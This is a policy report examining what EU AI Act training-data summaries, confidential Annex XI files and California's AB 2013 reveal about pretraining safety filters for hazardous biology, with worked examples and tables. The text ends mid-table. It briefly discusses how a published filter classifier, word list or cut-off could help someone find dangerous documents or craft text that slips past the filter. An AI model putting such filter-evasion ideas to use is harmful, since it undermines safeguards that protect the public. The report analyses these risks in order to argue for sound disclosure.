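Unlike LAION, most large developers keep their training data private, but since August 2025 European Union law has required them to publish a summary of it. Readers can learn a good deal from the summary about where the data came from, but much less about how the developer selected it. A developer can complete every compulsory field without mentioning a filter for dangerous knowledge.

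### The legal duty

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, using a template from the AI Office. The provider is the company or body that places the model on the EU market. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation rules but must still publish this summary.

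According to Recital 107, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, the summary should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests to exercise their rights, while protecting trade secrets. It should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The Commission consulted on how to balance these aims, received more than 430 responses, and published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect.

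The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists several interests besides copyright, including data protection, consumer rights, non-discrimination, fair competition, and researchers' freedom to study the risks and harms associated with the data. Safety research is therefore among the stated purposes, although few of the template's fields support it.

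| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Providers must publish a summary for each model they newly place on the EU market |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce the duty |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

Providers must publish the summary by the day the model goes on the market, on their own website and wherever they distribute the model. If they train the model further on new data, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. For an older model, a provider that cannot recover some of the information may omit it if it says so and explains why.

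The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and any provider with a turnover below €500 million, even a start-up with almost no revenue, could be fined up to €15 million. The AI Office may verify that a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it does not check whether a particular book or article was in the data.

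### What providers have to fill in

The summary covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Providers therefore don't have to decide whether material such as the instructions in Apertus's last pretraining stage counts as pretraining data. But they report the stages together, so a reader usually can't tell which data was used at which stage.

The first part identifies the provider and the model, and gives the size of the data in broad bands. Providers choose a band for each modality, meaning each type of data:

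| Modality | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | over 10 trillion |
| Images | under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | over 1 billion |
| Audio | under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | over 1 million |
| Video | under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | over 1 million |

The middle band for text spans a factor of 10,000, so a hobbyist's model trained on 2 billion tokens and a commercial one trained on 9 trillion would have the same entry. Providers may instead give an approximate size in another unit. They also describe the kinds of content, the languages, and the date they last collected data.

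The second part deals with sources, and the required detail varies a great deal between them:

| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | names and links for the large ones, a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | whether it has any such licences, and for which modalities |
| Other private datasets | names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
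| Websites the provider scraped | crawlers used and their behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains |
| User data | whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and which services |
| Synthetic data | whether it made any, for which modalities, and which AI models generated it |
| Anything else | a description, for example of books it scanned or data that people labelled for it |

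A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same modality used in training. Providers measure this share after filtering, and they must not split a dataset to keep it under the threshold.

The summary requires the least detail about licensed data. The Commission reasons that rightsholders already know what they licensed because they signed the contracts. That is enough for copyright purposes, but a safety researcher who wants to know whether a model was trained on a publisher's virology journals will learn only that the provider has licensed some text.

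For scraped websites, providers rank domains by how much content they took from each and publish the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies publish the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The list covers only what the provider scraped itself or had someone scrape for it. A provider that uses Common Crawl names it as a public dataset and doesn't list the websites in it. Anyone can look up a site in Common Crawl, but they can't see whether the provider filtered out its pages.

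The third part covers data processing. Providers describe how they respected opt-outs by copyright holders, including which opt-out signals they and their suppliers followed. EU copyright law allows text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of material) unless the copyright holder has opted out. Providers also describe in general terms what they did to avoid or remove content illegal under EU law, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. They can add any other information about processing in an optional last field.

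### A worked example

Suppose a large provider scraped two million domains, which gave it 4 trillion tokens of text after filtering, and took another 8 trillion from public datasets. It used no other data. For the public datasets, the threshold is

$$0.03\times 8\ \text{trillion}=240\ \text{billion tokens}.$$

| Public dataset | Tokens | Share of public text | Must the provider name it? |
|---|---|---|---|
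| English web pages | 5.2 trillion | 65% | yes |
| Web pages in other languages | 1.6 trillion | 20% | yes |
| Computer code | 640 billion | 8% | yes |
| Scientific papers | 200 billion | 2.5% | no |
| Archive of forum posts | 160 billion | 2% | no |
| Stories about AI systems | 11 billion | 0.14% | no |
| 40 smaller datasets | 189 billion | 2.4% | no |

The provider has to name three datasets and can describe the other 43 in general terms. It would select the highest size band because its training data totals 12 trillion tokens.

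Some of the unnamed datasets are among the most important for safety. The scientific papers might contain most of what the model learns about dangerous pathogens. The stories about AI make up about 0.09% of the 12 trillion tokens. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding roughly that share at the end was enough to change the models' choices. A conscientious provider might mention both datasets in its general description, but a provider could also write just "scientific and literary text in several languages".

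The threshold depends on how much public data the provider uses. If this provider had taken only 100 billion tokens from public datasets, it would have to name every public dataset larger than 3 billion tokens. So companies that rely on their own scraping have to name much smaller public datasets than companies that rely on public collections.

Of the two million domains, the provider must list 200,000. A small company with the same data would compare 5%, which is 100,000 domains, with 1,000 and list only 1,000. How much of the text these lists cover depends on how unevenly it is spread. Suppose the second-largest site supplied half as much text as the largest, the third a third as much, and so on. The longer list would then cover

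$$\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{200{,}000} 1/r}{\sum_{r=1}^{2{,}000{,}000} 1/r}\approx\frac{12.8}{15.1}\approx 85\%$$

of the scraped text, and the small company's list about half.

The long list is therefore fairly informative about most of the data. The 1.8 million missing domains would mostly be small sites, such as personal blogs, local newspapers and specialist forums. Their owners cannot learn from the summary whether the provider used their work. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders this on request, but doing so is voluntary.

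Even when a domain is listed, readers can learn little about the content behind it. Providers give only the main part of the address, such as "example.com", so a platform that hosts a million blogs appears as one entry. A government health site with both vaccination leaflets and technical papers on pathogens would also be one entry.

### What the summary leaves out

The European Commission states in its notice that providers do not have to disclose the exact mixture. In the example, the forum archive supplies 160 billion of the 12 trillion tokens, or 1.3%. If the provider trained on the archive five times and on everything else once, the archive would account for about 6% of training. The summary would not have to change, because providers report the size of the data before training begins.

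The summary also leaves out the order of the data. Two models could have the same summary even if one trained on documents about misaligned AIs throughout and the other only at the end, a difference that mattered in *Alignment Pretraining*.

A provider does not have to state the amount or purpose of its synthetic data. One company might use an AI model to write stories that teach a new model how a good AI behaves, and another might use the same AI model to generate millions of mathematics exercises. Both would tick "yes", choose "text" and name the model. The field also excludes the use of AI to clean or enrich data, so Llama 3, whose ratings helped select Apertus's English pages, would not have to be listed there.

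Providers can also leave out most of the records that a filtering pipeline produces: the cut-offs, the share of documents removed, the languages a classifier did not cover, and the copies put back after deduplication. The Commission chose this level of detail to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data".

A company that modifies someone else's model enough to become the provider of the new one reports only the data it added, and links to the original model's summary if there is one. If the original was on the market before August 2025, its summary may not be due until August 2027. Until then, a reader of the new model's summary might learn about a few billion tokens of fine-tuning data but nothing about the trillions used in pretraining.

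### Two models that differ only in a safety filter

Suppose the provider in the example trains two models on the same sources. It trains Model A on all 12 trillion tokens. Before training Model B, it removes documents about hazardous biology, using a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance*. If the filter removes 9% of the tokens, about 10.9 trillion remain.

| Entry | Model A, no filter | Model B, filtered |
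|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | over 10 trillion tokens | over 10 trillion tokens |
| Kinds of content | web pages, code, scientific text | web pages, code, scientific text |
| Large public datasets | three names and links | the same three |
| How it selected parts of those datasets | "for quality" | "for quality and safety" |
| Scraped domains | 200,000 names | almost the same names |
| Synthetic data | no | no |
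| Copyright opt-outs | robots.txt | robots.txt |
| Illegal content | screened against lists of known material | the same |

A filter meant to reduce a dangerous capability would not belong in the template's field on illegal content, the most obvious place to mention it, because most of what such a filter removes is lawful, including published virology papers. The template also specifies that the measures reported in that field "do not include data selection practices". Its example is selecting data to increase a model's capability, so one could argue that a filter meant to reduce a capability is different. The field might cover a narrower filter for terrorist bomb-making manuals.

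The entry that differs comes from a question about large public datasets, which requires a provider that used only part of one to state "the general approach to selecting those parts". The Commission treats a filtered dataset as the same dataset, so a provider that filters a public web collection has used part of it and should answer. This is the only compulsory question that could reveal a safety filter.

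However, the question applies only to the large public datasets. The provider does not have to answer it for the 4 trillion tokens it scraped, or for the unnamed collection of scientific papers, where a biology filter would probably remove the largest share. A provider that used only scraped and licensed data would not have to answer the question at all.

The answer can also be very short. Model B's provider could write that it removed documents on hazardous biology with a word list and a classifier, which would give readers the filter's target and some of its method. Or it could write "for quality and safety", as in the table. Model A's provider could truthfully write the same if it had removed some toxic text. Neither the longer answer nor the shorter one would include the share of documents removed, the filter's errors, or any test of whether the filter worked. The summary for Apertus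 1.5 similarly omits the toxicity filter's exemptions.

The filter might leave one other trace. If it removed nearly everything from a virology journal's website, that domain could drop off Model B's list. But a reader would have to compare both lists to notice, and the journal might be missing for other reasons, such as a copyright opt-out.

### The first published summaries

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched the web, developers' compliance pages, technical reports and model release pages for summaries. They report in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) that they found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

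They did find four documents that were clearly meant as summaries, and a fifth, from Microsoft, that closely resembled the template. They assessed each one with up to 242 metrics, such as whether the provider gave its name and whether it gave its contact details. They scored each metric 0, 0.5 or 1 and gave the more important ones greater weight. The transparency grade combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness grade depends on how easily people can obtain and understand the information.

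| Model and publisher | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9%, A | 97.1%, A+ |
| Bielik v3, SpeakLeash | 88.0%, B+ | 71.1%, C+ |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87.0%, B+ | 94.7%, A |
| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | 82.5%, B+ | 86.0%, B+ |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33.3%, D | 24.5%, F |

Microsoft's document lacked whole sections. Where it should have stated whether Microsoft used public data, it had a sentence about following personal information laws. Blankvoort and colleagues were not sure that Microsoft intended the document as the legally required summary.

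These grades measure how well a provider filled in the template, not how much a reader learns about the data. Bria AI trained its image model only on licensed material, so few of the questions applied, and the grading excludes questions that don't apply. Its summary earned an A for usefulness while disclosing little about what was in the images. The assessors also saw only the documents, not the private data behind them, so the correctness score doesn't show whether an entry is true.

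Bielik is an example of how a modified model's original pretraining data can go unreported. Blankvoort and colleagues describe it as a fine-tuned version of a model from Mistral, and they found no summary from that company. Readers of Bielik's summary could learn about the Polish legal and administrative text that SpeakLeash added, but not about the data Mistral used for pretraining.

Companies have until 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025, so the missing summaries from the six large companies were not all necessarily breaches. But Blankvoort and colleagues point out that many major providers had released updated models since the duty began. Google and OpenAI told Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements. There was also no standard place to publish summaries, which made it hard to prove that one did not exist. Blankvoort and colleagues propose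 a central EU portal for all summaries, with an online form instead of free text.

### The August 2026 requests for information

The AI Office's power to enforce the duty began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and describes the Office's approach before then as very cooperative. A legal analysis published by Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late, because Borak (2026) reported the requests for the news service MLex on 26 August. The 29 August date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* dates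 her post to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

The requests fell into two sets. The first, sent to developers of advanced models, covered safety and security and followed incidents that summer in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the recipients. The second set covered copyright and training data and, according to Mondaq, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These companies had to provide the summaries and explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. A company that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer faces the same maximum fine as one that never publishes a summary.

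The number of companies that lacked a summary is less certain. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, as saying that more than 30 companies had received requests in the two areas together, so fewer might have received requests about summaries. But some companies without a summary may have received no request. Virkkunen said that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

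By October, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes the replies as concerning safety and security, and notes that a request does not mean a company has broken the law. The Commission has not named the recipients, so its requests do not show which of the six large providers have published a summary since January. Regnier explained that these were simple requests and that talks with all the companies were continuing. Withholding the names of companies under inquiry is reasonable, but providers have a duty to publish their summaries, and the Commission could list the models that have one without accusing anyone.

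### Is the level of detail right?

In its answers to common questions, the European Commission defends the template as a balance. It argues that the template will help rightsholders judge what types of content a provider used and how far the provider respected the conditions for lawful text and data mining, but it also wants to limit the administrative burden to what the summary's purpose requires.

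Fast Company's *The EU's AI Act raises questions about data transparency and trade secrets* reported in 2024, before the template existed, that AI companies were highly resistant to disclosure and regarded their training data as a trade secret. The head of Photoroom, an image-editing company, said it would be "a dream come true" to see competitors' datasets. The final template largely addresses this concern, because a competitor could not rebuild a corpus from size ranges and a list of domains, though it could still learn which websites a rival considered worth scraping.

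Rightsholders need finer detail than providers want to give. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort and colleagues argue that without knowing what data developers use, rightsholders can't verify that AI companies respect their preferences. The template helps a large newspaper, which can look for its domain in the list, but does little for a novelist, because providers don't have to list individual works and a single book has no domain of its own. Blankvoort and colleagues think the template has "significant shortcomings" but is for now the best chance of seeing what leading models are trained on.

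They also argue that if small teams can publish a good summary, well-funded companies can too. This is convincing about the paperwork but less so about why companies are reluctant to disclose. A project like Apertus, which had already published its data sources, reveals nothing new by listing them in the summary. A company that keeps its sources secret and faces copyright lawsuits takes a greater risk by filling in the same form.

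There are good safety reasons not to publish an exact mixture or a list of the weapons documents that a filter missed. Those reasons do not apply to disclosing that the provider removed documents on hazardous biology, or roughly what share of the data they made up. O'Brien and colleagues published far more than that about their own filter. The AI Office can ask for the rest in confidence, as part of the technical documentation that providers must keep.

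Providers can already describe a safety filter in the template's optional field. The Commission has committed to reviewing the template where experience shows a need, and it could then require that description for every source, including scraped and licensed data. One legal objection is that Article 53(1)(d) covers the content "used for training", and a filter determines what a provider did not use. The Commission evidently does not read the article that narrowly, because the template already has a field on the removal of illegal content.

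## What developers say about safety filtering and what the EU can ask in confidence

Developers do not have to mention a filter for dangerous knowledge in the EU's public summary, but many describe their filtering, usually in a sentence or two, in the system card or technical report they publish with a model to explain its training, tests and safeguards. EU law also requires many providers to keep a fuller, confidential file for the AI Office on how they chose and filtered their data, but the standard form for that file has no field for a filter's error rates or the share of data it removed. Officials would have to ask for those figures.

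### Published descriptions of safety filters

To judge a filter, a reader needs to know its target, its method, the share of data it removed, its error rates and its effect in tests. The table shows what six developers disclosed about their filters' targets and methods in documents on major models.

| Developer and model | Year | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 2024 | unsafe or adult websites, and sites with a lot of personal data | removed whole websites |
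| OpenAI, gpt-oss | 2025 | harmful content, especially hazardous biology | reused filters built for GPT-4o |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | "safety", with no further detail | not given |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 2025 | not given | "classification", with no further detail |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | 2025 | not given | labelled text for safety, among other qualities |
| Reflection, Beam | 2026 | sexual content and personal data | "automated filtering" |

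None of the six reported the share of data its safety filter removed, the filter's error rates, or a comparison of models trained with and without it. Several of these models now have successors, whose documents may include more of this information.

OpenAI's description is the most useful because it names a dangerous kind of knowledge. But readers could not tell from it whether the filter worked, and Wallace and colleagues found the filter ineffective. Google's "safety filtering" could mean removing pornography, bomb-making instructions or both. Anthropic's researchers published test scores with and without a filter for weapons information, but for an experimental model rather than a version of Claude.

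In 2025 Stella Biderman of the *Deep Ignorance* team complained that large companies revealed little about such work. Beam, released in November 2026, suggests that newer developers may not reveal much more. Its developer, Reflection, wrote one paragraph about safety filtering but many pages about filtering for quality. The *Beam Model Technical Report* shows how different the two accounts are:

| Fact | Filtering for quality | Filtering for safety |
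|---|---|---|
| Target | low-quality text, with separate rules for mathematics, code, science and general English | sexual content and personal data |
| Method | written rules, then trained classifiers for most subjects | "automated filtering" |
| Share removed | deduplication and filtering cut English web text from 101 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion | not given |
| Error rates | for example, 98.2% precision and 96.5% recall at finding blank scanned pages | not given |
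| Tested effect | a standard classifier would need 35% more computing power for the same result on web text | not given |

Reflection measured how often its blank-page detector wrongly dropped a good page (0.06% of the time), so it could probably also estimate how often a safety filter drops harmless text. It tested every change to its pretraining mixture on a series of smaller models, and could have tested a safety filter the same way.

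The report gives more detail about safety in post-training. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the data in one fine-tuning stage, and the finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in Reflection's own tests. But Beam is an open-weight model, and people who download it can undo much of that training.

### What Beam's test scores reveal

Reflection's plan to add filters for individual harms later suggests that Beam had no filter for hazardous biology. Beam's test scores are consistent with that. It correctly answered 52% of 107 questions about practical virology, compared with 21.1% for human experts, and tied for third among 13 open models. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and a high score does not show that a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

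Some of Beam's scientific knowledge probably comes from choices Reflection made to improve data quality. Common web filters would have removed 80% to 88% of the mathematical, scientific and programming web text that Reflection kept. Science, technology and mathematics made up about 24% of the tokens used in pretraining, and Beam was trained on each of those tokens about twice on average. Reflection mentions none of this in its paragraph on safety filtering. A regulator that asked only about safety filters could miss decisions that gave the model more scientific knowledge.

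Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which means the model does not materially add to the threat compared with similar open-weight models. This is a reasonable way to assess one release, but if every developer compares its model with other unfiltered models, none has much reason to filter.

How developers score refusals also affects what a test can show about a filter. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities. This is cautious, because a model that refuses may still know the answer. But it can hide the effect of a filter, because a model that refuses and lacks the knowledge can score as well as one that has it. In Beam's virology test, a refusal counted as a wrong answer, so a model could score badly despite having the knowledge. Tests of filters therefore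 need to report refusals separately.

### How disclosure compares across companies

The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index has three criteria on data processing, which cover the methods a company used, the purpose of each, and how the company carried it out. A safety filter would fall under these, but the index has no separate criterion for one. Its criteria on safeguards cover only post-training. OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 80% on the safeguards criteria and 0% on the properties of their training data.

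Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each met at most 3 of the 34 criteria on the resources used to build a model, which include data and computing power. Mistral and Midjourney met none. Eight of the 13 companies met none of the five criteria on data properties, and only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. The average score on the whole index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, since Wan and colleagues made some criteria stricter and 55 of the 100 were new.

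The EU has tried to improve documentation through its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, compared the public documentation of 39 models using 21 questions based on the AI Act. Models from companies that had signed the Code scored slightly higher overall but lower on training and data:

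| Measure | Signatories | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Average total, out of 42 | 27.6 | 26.3 |
| Training and data | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Use and deployment | 63.0% | 46.8% |

Only 7 of the 39 models had full documentation of how their developers curated the data. The developers of 20 models had published nothing about measures against unsuitable training data.

The difference in total scores is small, less than a quarter of the six-point gap between the two Apertus models (38 and 32), which share a technical report and most of their data. The signatories' lower score on data may also reflect which models were sampled. Dalerci and colleagues note that the other group included more open-weight releases, whose developers tend to publish more about how they built their models.

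These results are weak evidence about whether the Code works. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o and Gemma 2, came out before the Code existed. The study also covered only public documents. Much of what signatories promise to document goes to the AI Office in confidence, so a company could follow the Code closely and still score badly.

### The confidential file

According to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), developers have had to document general-purpose models under two annexes to the AI Act since August 2025. Annex XI covers technical documentation, which a provider must give the AI Office on request. Annex XII covers what a provider must tell companies that build products on its model.

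Annex XI requires providers to describe the type and origin of their data and how they obtained, selected and curated it, for example by cleaning and filtering. Providers must also describe how they detect unsuitable sources and bias. For the training process as a whole, they must explain their key design choices, including the reasons and assumptions behind them. The public summary doesn't require this explanation, which may show what misuse a developer had in mind when it chose a filter.

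Those reasons may be weak. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A developer without such a list would struggle to explain why it filtered out material on pathogens but not, for example, on nerve agents.

The Code of Practice includes a standard Model Documentation Form for this information. It has separate fields for where the data came from, how the provider selected and processed the data, and how it looked for unsuitable sources. Most of these fields call for a general description of a few hundred words or less. A provider could fill one in by saying only that it has a biology filter that uses a word list and a classifier. Signatories also agree to keep the documentation for ten years after releasing the model, which would help if someone later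 discovered a problem with a data source.

Companies that build on a model are entitled to know the type and origin of its data and the curation methods. Signatories normally have 14 days to answer their requests. Without this information, a company making hospital software might find a model weak on infectious diseases and fine-tune it on medical papers, unaware that it could be restoring some of the biology knowledge that the original developer had filtered out of the training data.

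The table shows who would learn what about a filter for hazardous biology:

| Fact | The public | Companies building on the model | The AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | possibly, in vague terms | general description | general description, with reasons for key choices |
| Exact word list and cut-off | no | no | if it asks |
| Share removed | no | no | if it asks |
| Error rates | no | no | if it asks |
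| Scores with and without the filter | no | no | if it asks and the provider ran the test |

A "no" here means that the provider has no duty to disclose the fact, though it may choose to.

### The exemption for open models

The Act exempts many open-source models from both annexes. If a developer releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, it does not have to keep the file unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

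Beam shows how large a model can be and still come close to qualifying. It has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for each token, and Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which gives

$$6\times(23.4\times10^{9})\times(23.8\times10^{12})\approx3.3\times10^{24}.$$

That is a third of the threshold. Reinforcement learning, which Reflection ran on 10,500 chips for four weeks, would add to the total, possibly by a lot. But a slightly smaller model with a qualifying licence might not need the file at all, which is a problem because filtering matters most for open-weight models.

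### Extra reporting for the most capable models

The safety and security chapter of the Code describes how providers of models with systemic risk can meet their additional duties. It gives filtering training data as one example of a safety measure. The example covers data that might give a model undesirable tendencies, so it includes the kind of text studied in *Alignment Pretraining* as well as dangerous knowledge.

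Signatories can choose other measures instead, but whatever they choose must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. This gives providers of open-weight models a strong reason to consider filtering. A provider that keeps its weights private could more easily argue that monitoring users' requests is enough.

A signatory must also send the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time it releases the model. The report describes the model's training data in general terms, lists the safety measures, explains why they are adequate and sets out their limitations. If a provider relies on a filter, a convincing report would need some evidence that the filter works, so the AI Office should receive some of the facts marked "if it asks" without asking. Signatories publish a shortened version only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they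 can remove sensitive details.

Martino Lena argues that the Code still leaves too much to providers, because it specifies the stages at which they should disclose information but lets them decide what is relevant. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the safety judgements companies have to make while developing a model. Providers would remain free to make their own choices but would have to explain each one. For data filtering, the list might include how much useful biology a developer was willing to lose and how many dangerous documents it was willing to miss. If every provider answered the same questions, the AI Office could compare their answers.

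### The powers in Articles 91 to 93

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. It must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline. The Commission could send a short request about filtering, asking what the provider tried to remove, from which datasets, how much it removed, what the filter got wrong, and how the provider knows it worked. The AI Office sent two sets of requests in August 2026, one about copyright and summaries of training data, and the other about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Mondaq's account does not mention any question about safety filtering.

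If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. They can access the model through its ordinary interface or by other technical means, including its source code. The article does not mention training data, whereas the Act explicitly gives authorities access to the training data of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission could argue that the "additional information" in Article 91 includes samples of a corpus, but a provider might dispute this.

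An evaluation could show that a model knows a lot about dangerous pathogens. The AI Office would find it much harder to learn how much a filter had helped, since that requires a second model trained without the filter. Article 91 covers information, so the Commission probably could not use it to make a company train that second model.

Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers are poorly suited to correcting a bad choice of pretraining data. Correcting the filtering after release would mean retraining the model from the start. Beam's training took nearly four weeks on 6,144 chips. The Commission would more likely require better monitoring or more safety training, but for an open-weight model, neither would change copies people had already downloaded. Questions about filtering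 are therefore most useful before a provider trains its next model.

According to Mondaq, companies that build on a model can also file complaints with the AI Office about the provider's documentation or its handling of systemic risks, and a well-supported complaint could lead to a formal request. But a company that knows only that its supplier "filtered for safety" has little evidence to support a complaint.

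### What should stay confidential

One of developers' two main reasons for keeping details of their data from the public is commercial. Reflection's classifiers and mixing methods saved it computing power, and a competitor could benefit from an exact description of them. This argument is much weaker for safety filters. A rival gains little from learning that a company removed 3% of its scientific papers because they dealt with dangerous pathogens.

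The other reason is security, and for some details it is a strong one. Someone looking for dangerous documents could take the classifier a developer uses to find and delete them, run it on a public web archive, and keep whatever it flagged. A detailed word list could be used the same way, and a list of documents that the filter missed would be worse. Publishing the exact cut-off could also help someone write harmful text that scored just below it.

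O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code, data and models, but their filter targeted only a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Even so, researchers had to register to obtain the papers used to build the filter's word list. A company that filters for real weapons information has more sensitive material to protect.

The security argument does not apply to most of the facts needed to judge a filter. Nobody can find a dangerous paper by learning that a developer removed 2% of its scientific text, that the filter caught about 90% of the dangerous documents in a test sample, or that the model's score on a standard test fell from 50% to 30%. An attacker might use a very low catch rate to choose which model to try, but anyone with access to the model could discover the weakness by testing it.

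Confidential reporting also depends on officials who know what to ask and can recognise a poor answer. Hausenloy and colleagues conceded that governments would first have to build this expertise. Outside researchers already have some of it and have found problems that developers missed, as with LAION-5B. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside leading AI companies. This could give officials a closer view of how a filter works, but outsiders would still have to trust the officials' judgement.

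There is a similar dispute over copyright. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) concludes that mandatory disclosures generally fall short of what enforcement would require. The European Parliament has called for a list of every copyrighted item used in training. The Code does not provide for one, although its signatories commit to identifying their web crawlers. Safety researchers need much less. They could learn a lot from half a page that gives the five facts needed to judge a filter and describes the method only in general terms.

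The AI Office could keep the word lists, the classifiers and the documents the filters missed confidential and still press providers to publish that half page. It could also publish combined figures itself, such as how many of the most capable models were trained on data filtered for hazardous biology and how many of their developers had tested the filter.

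## California's training data law and the xAI lawsuit

The EU requires both a public summary and a confidential file, but California's training data law requires only a public summary. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), usually called AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to describe their training data on their own websites since 1 January 2026. The description must cover any cleaning of each dataset and its purpose, so a developer that filters out dangerous knowledge has an obvious place to report it. OpenAI's summary covers the subject in little more than a sentence. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, posted a limited summary and sued to stop California from demanding more.

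### Who must publish, and what

Assembly Member Jacqui Irwin introduced the bill in January 2024, and the governor signed it that September. According to Perkins Coie's *AB 2013*, the bill's aims included helping people compare competing systems and take precautions against a system's shortcomings.

Section 3111 of the California Civil Code requires a developer to post documentation of its training data before making a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians. The requirement applies to systems released since January 2022, including free ones. A developer is anyone who builds such a system for the public or substantially modifies one, which can include a company that fine-tunes someone else's model. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law has no size threshold and no general exemption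 for open-weight models.

The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers at least twelve topics:

1. their sources or owners
2. how they further the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a range
4. the types of data points
5. whether they include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
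6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information (data about groups of consumers)
9. whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified them, and for what purpose
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used them
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

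The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity or flying aircraft in US airspace, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. It also doesn't apply to models that a company uses only internally, however capable they are.

Of the topics California's law covers, cleaning and processing matters most for safety. In the EU template, the only compulsory question that could reveal a safety filter covers large public datasets, whereas California's requirement also covers scraped and licensed data. A developer could write, "We removed documents on hazardous biology from our web and scientific text, to make the model less useful for building weapons." That would be high-level, and readers would learn what was removed and why. California's law does not expressly require developers to disclose the share of data removed, the filter's errors or any test of its effect.

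The law requires less disclosure about synthetic data. As under the EU template, a developer has to state whether it used any, but does not have to say what it was for.

AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026), Sokhansanj expects enforcement through California's Unfair Competition Law, probably at the attorney general's discretion. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has requested money from that law's fund to monitor the summaries. When Sokhansanj wrote in January 2026, the attorney general had not explained how detailed a summary must be or taken action against anyone. According to *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (Goodwin, 2026), many developers appeared to be waiting to see what the largest companies would post.

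### What the companies posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* has fewer than 300 words and covers all the company's systems together. Anthropic's summary is longer and goes through the topics one by one, but neither document names any datasets.

| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | public data, partners, users, human trainers and researchers | public web pages collected by a crawler, outside suppliers, users, human evaluators |
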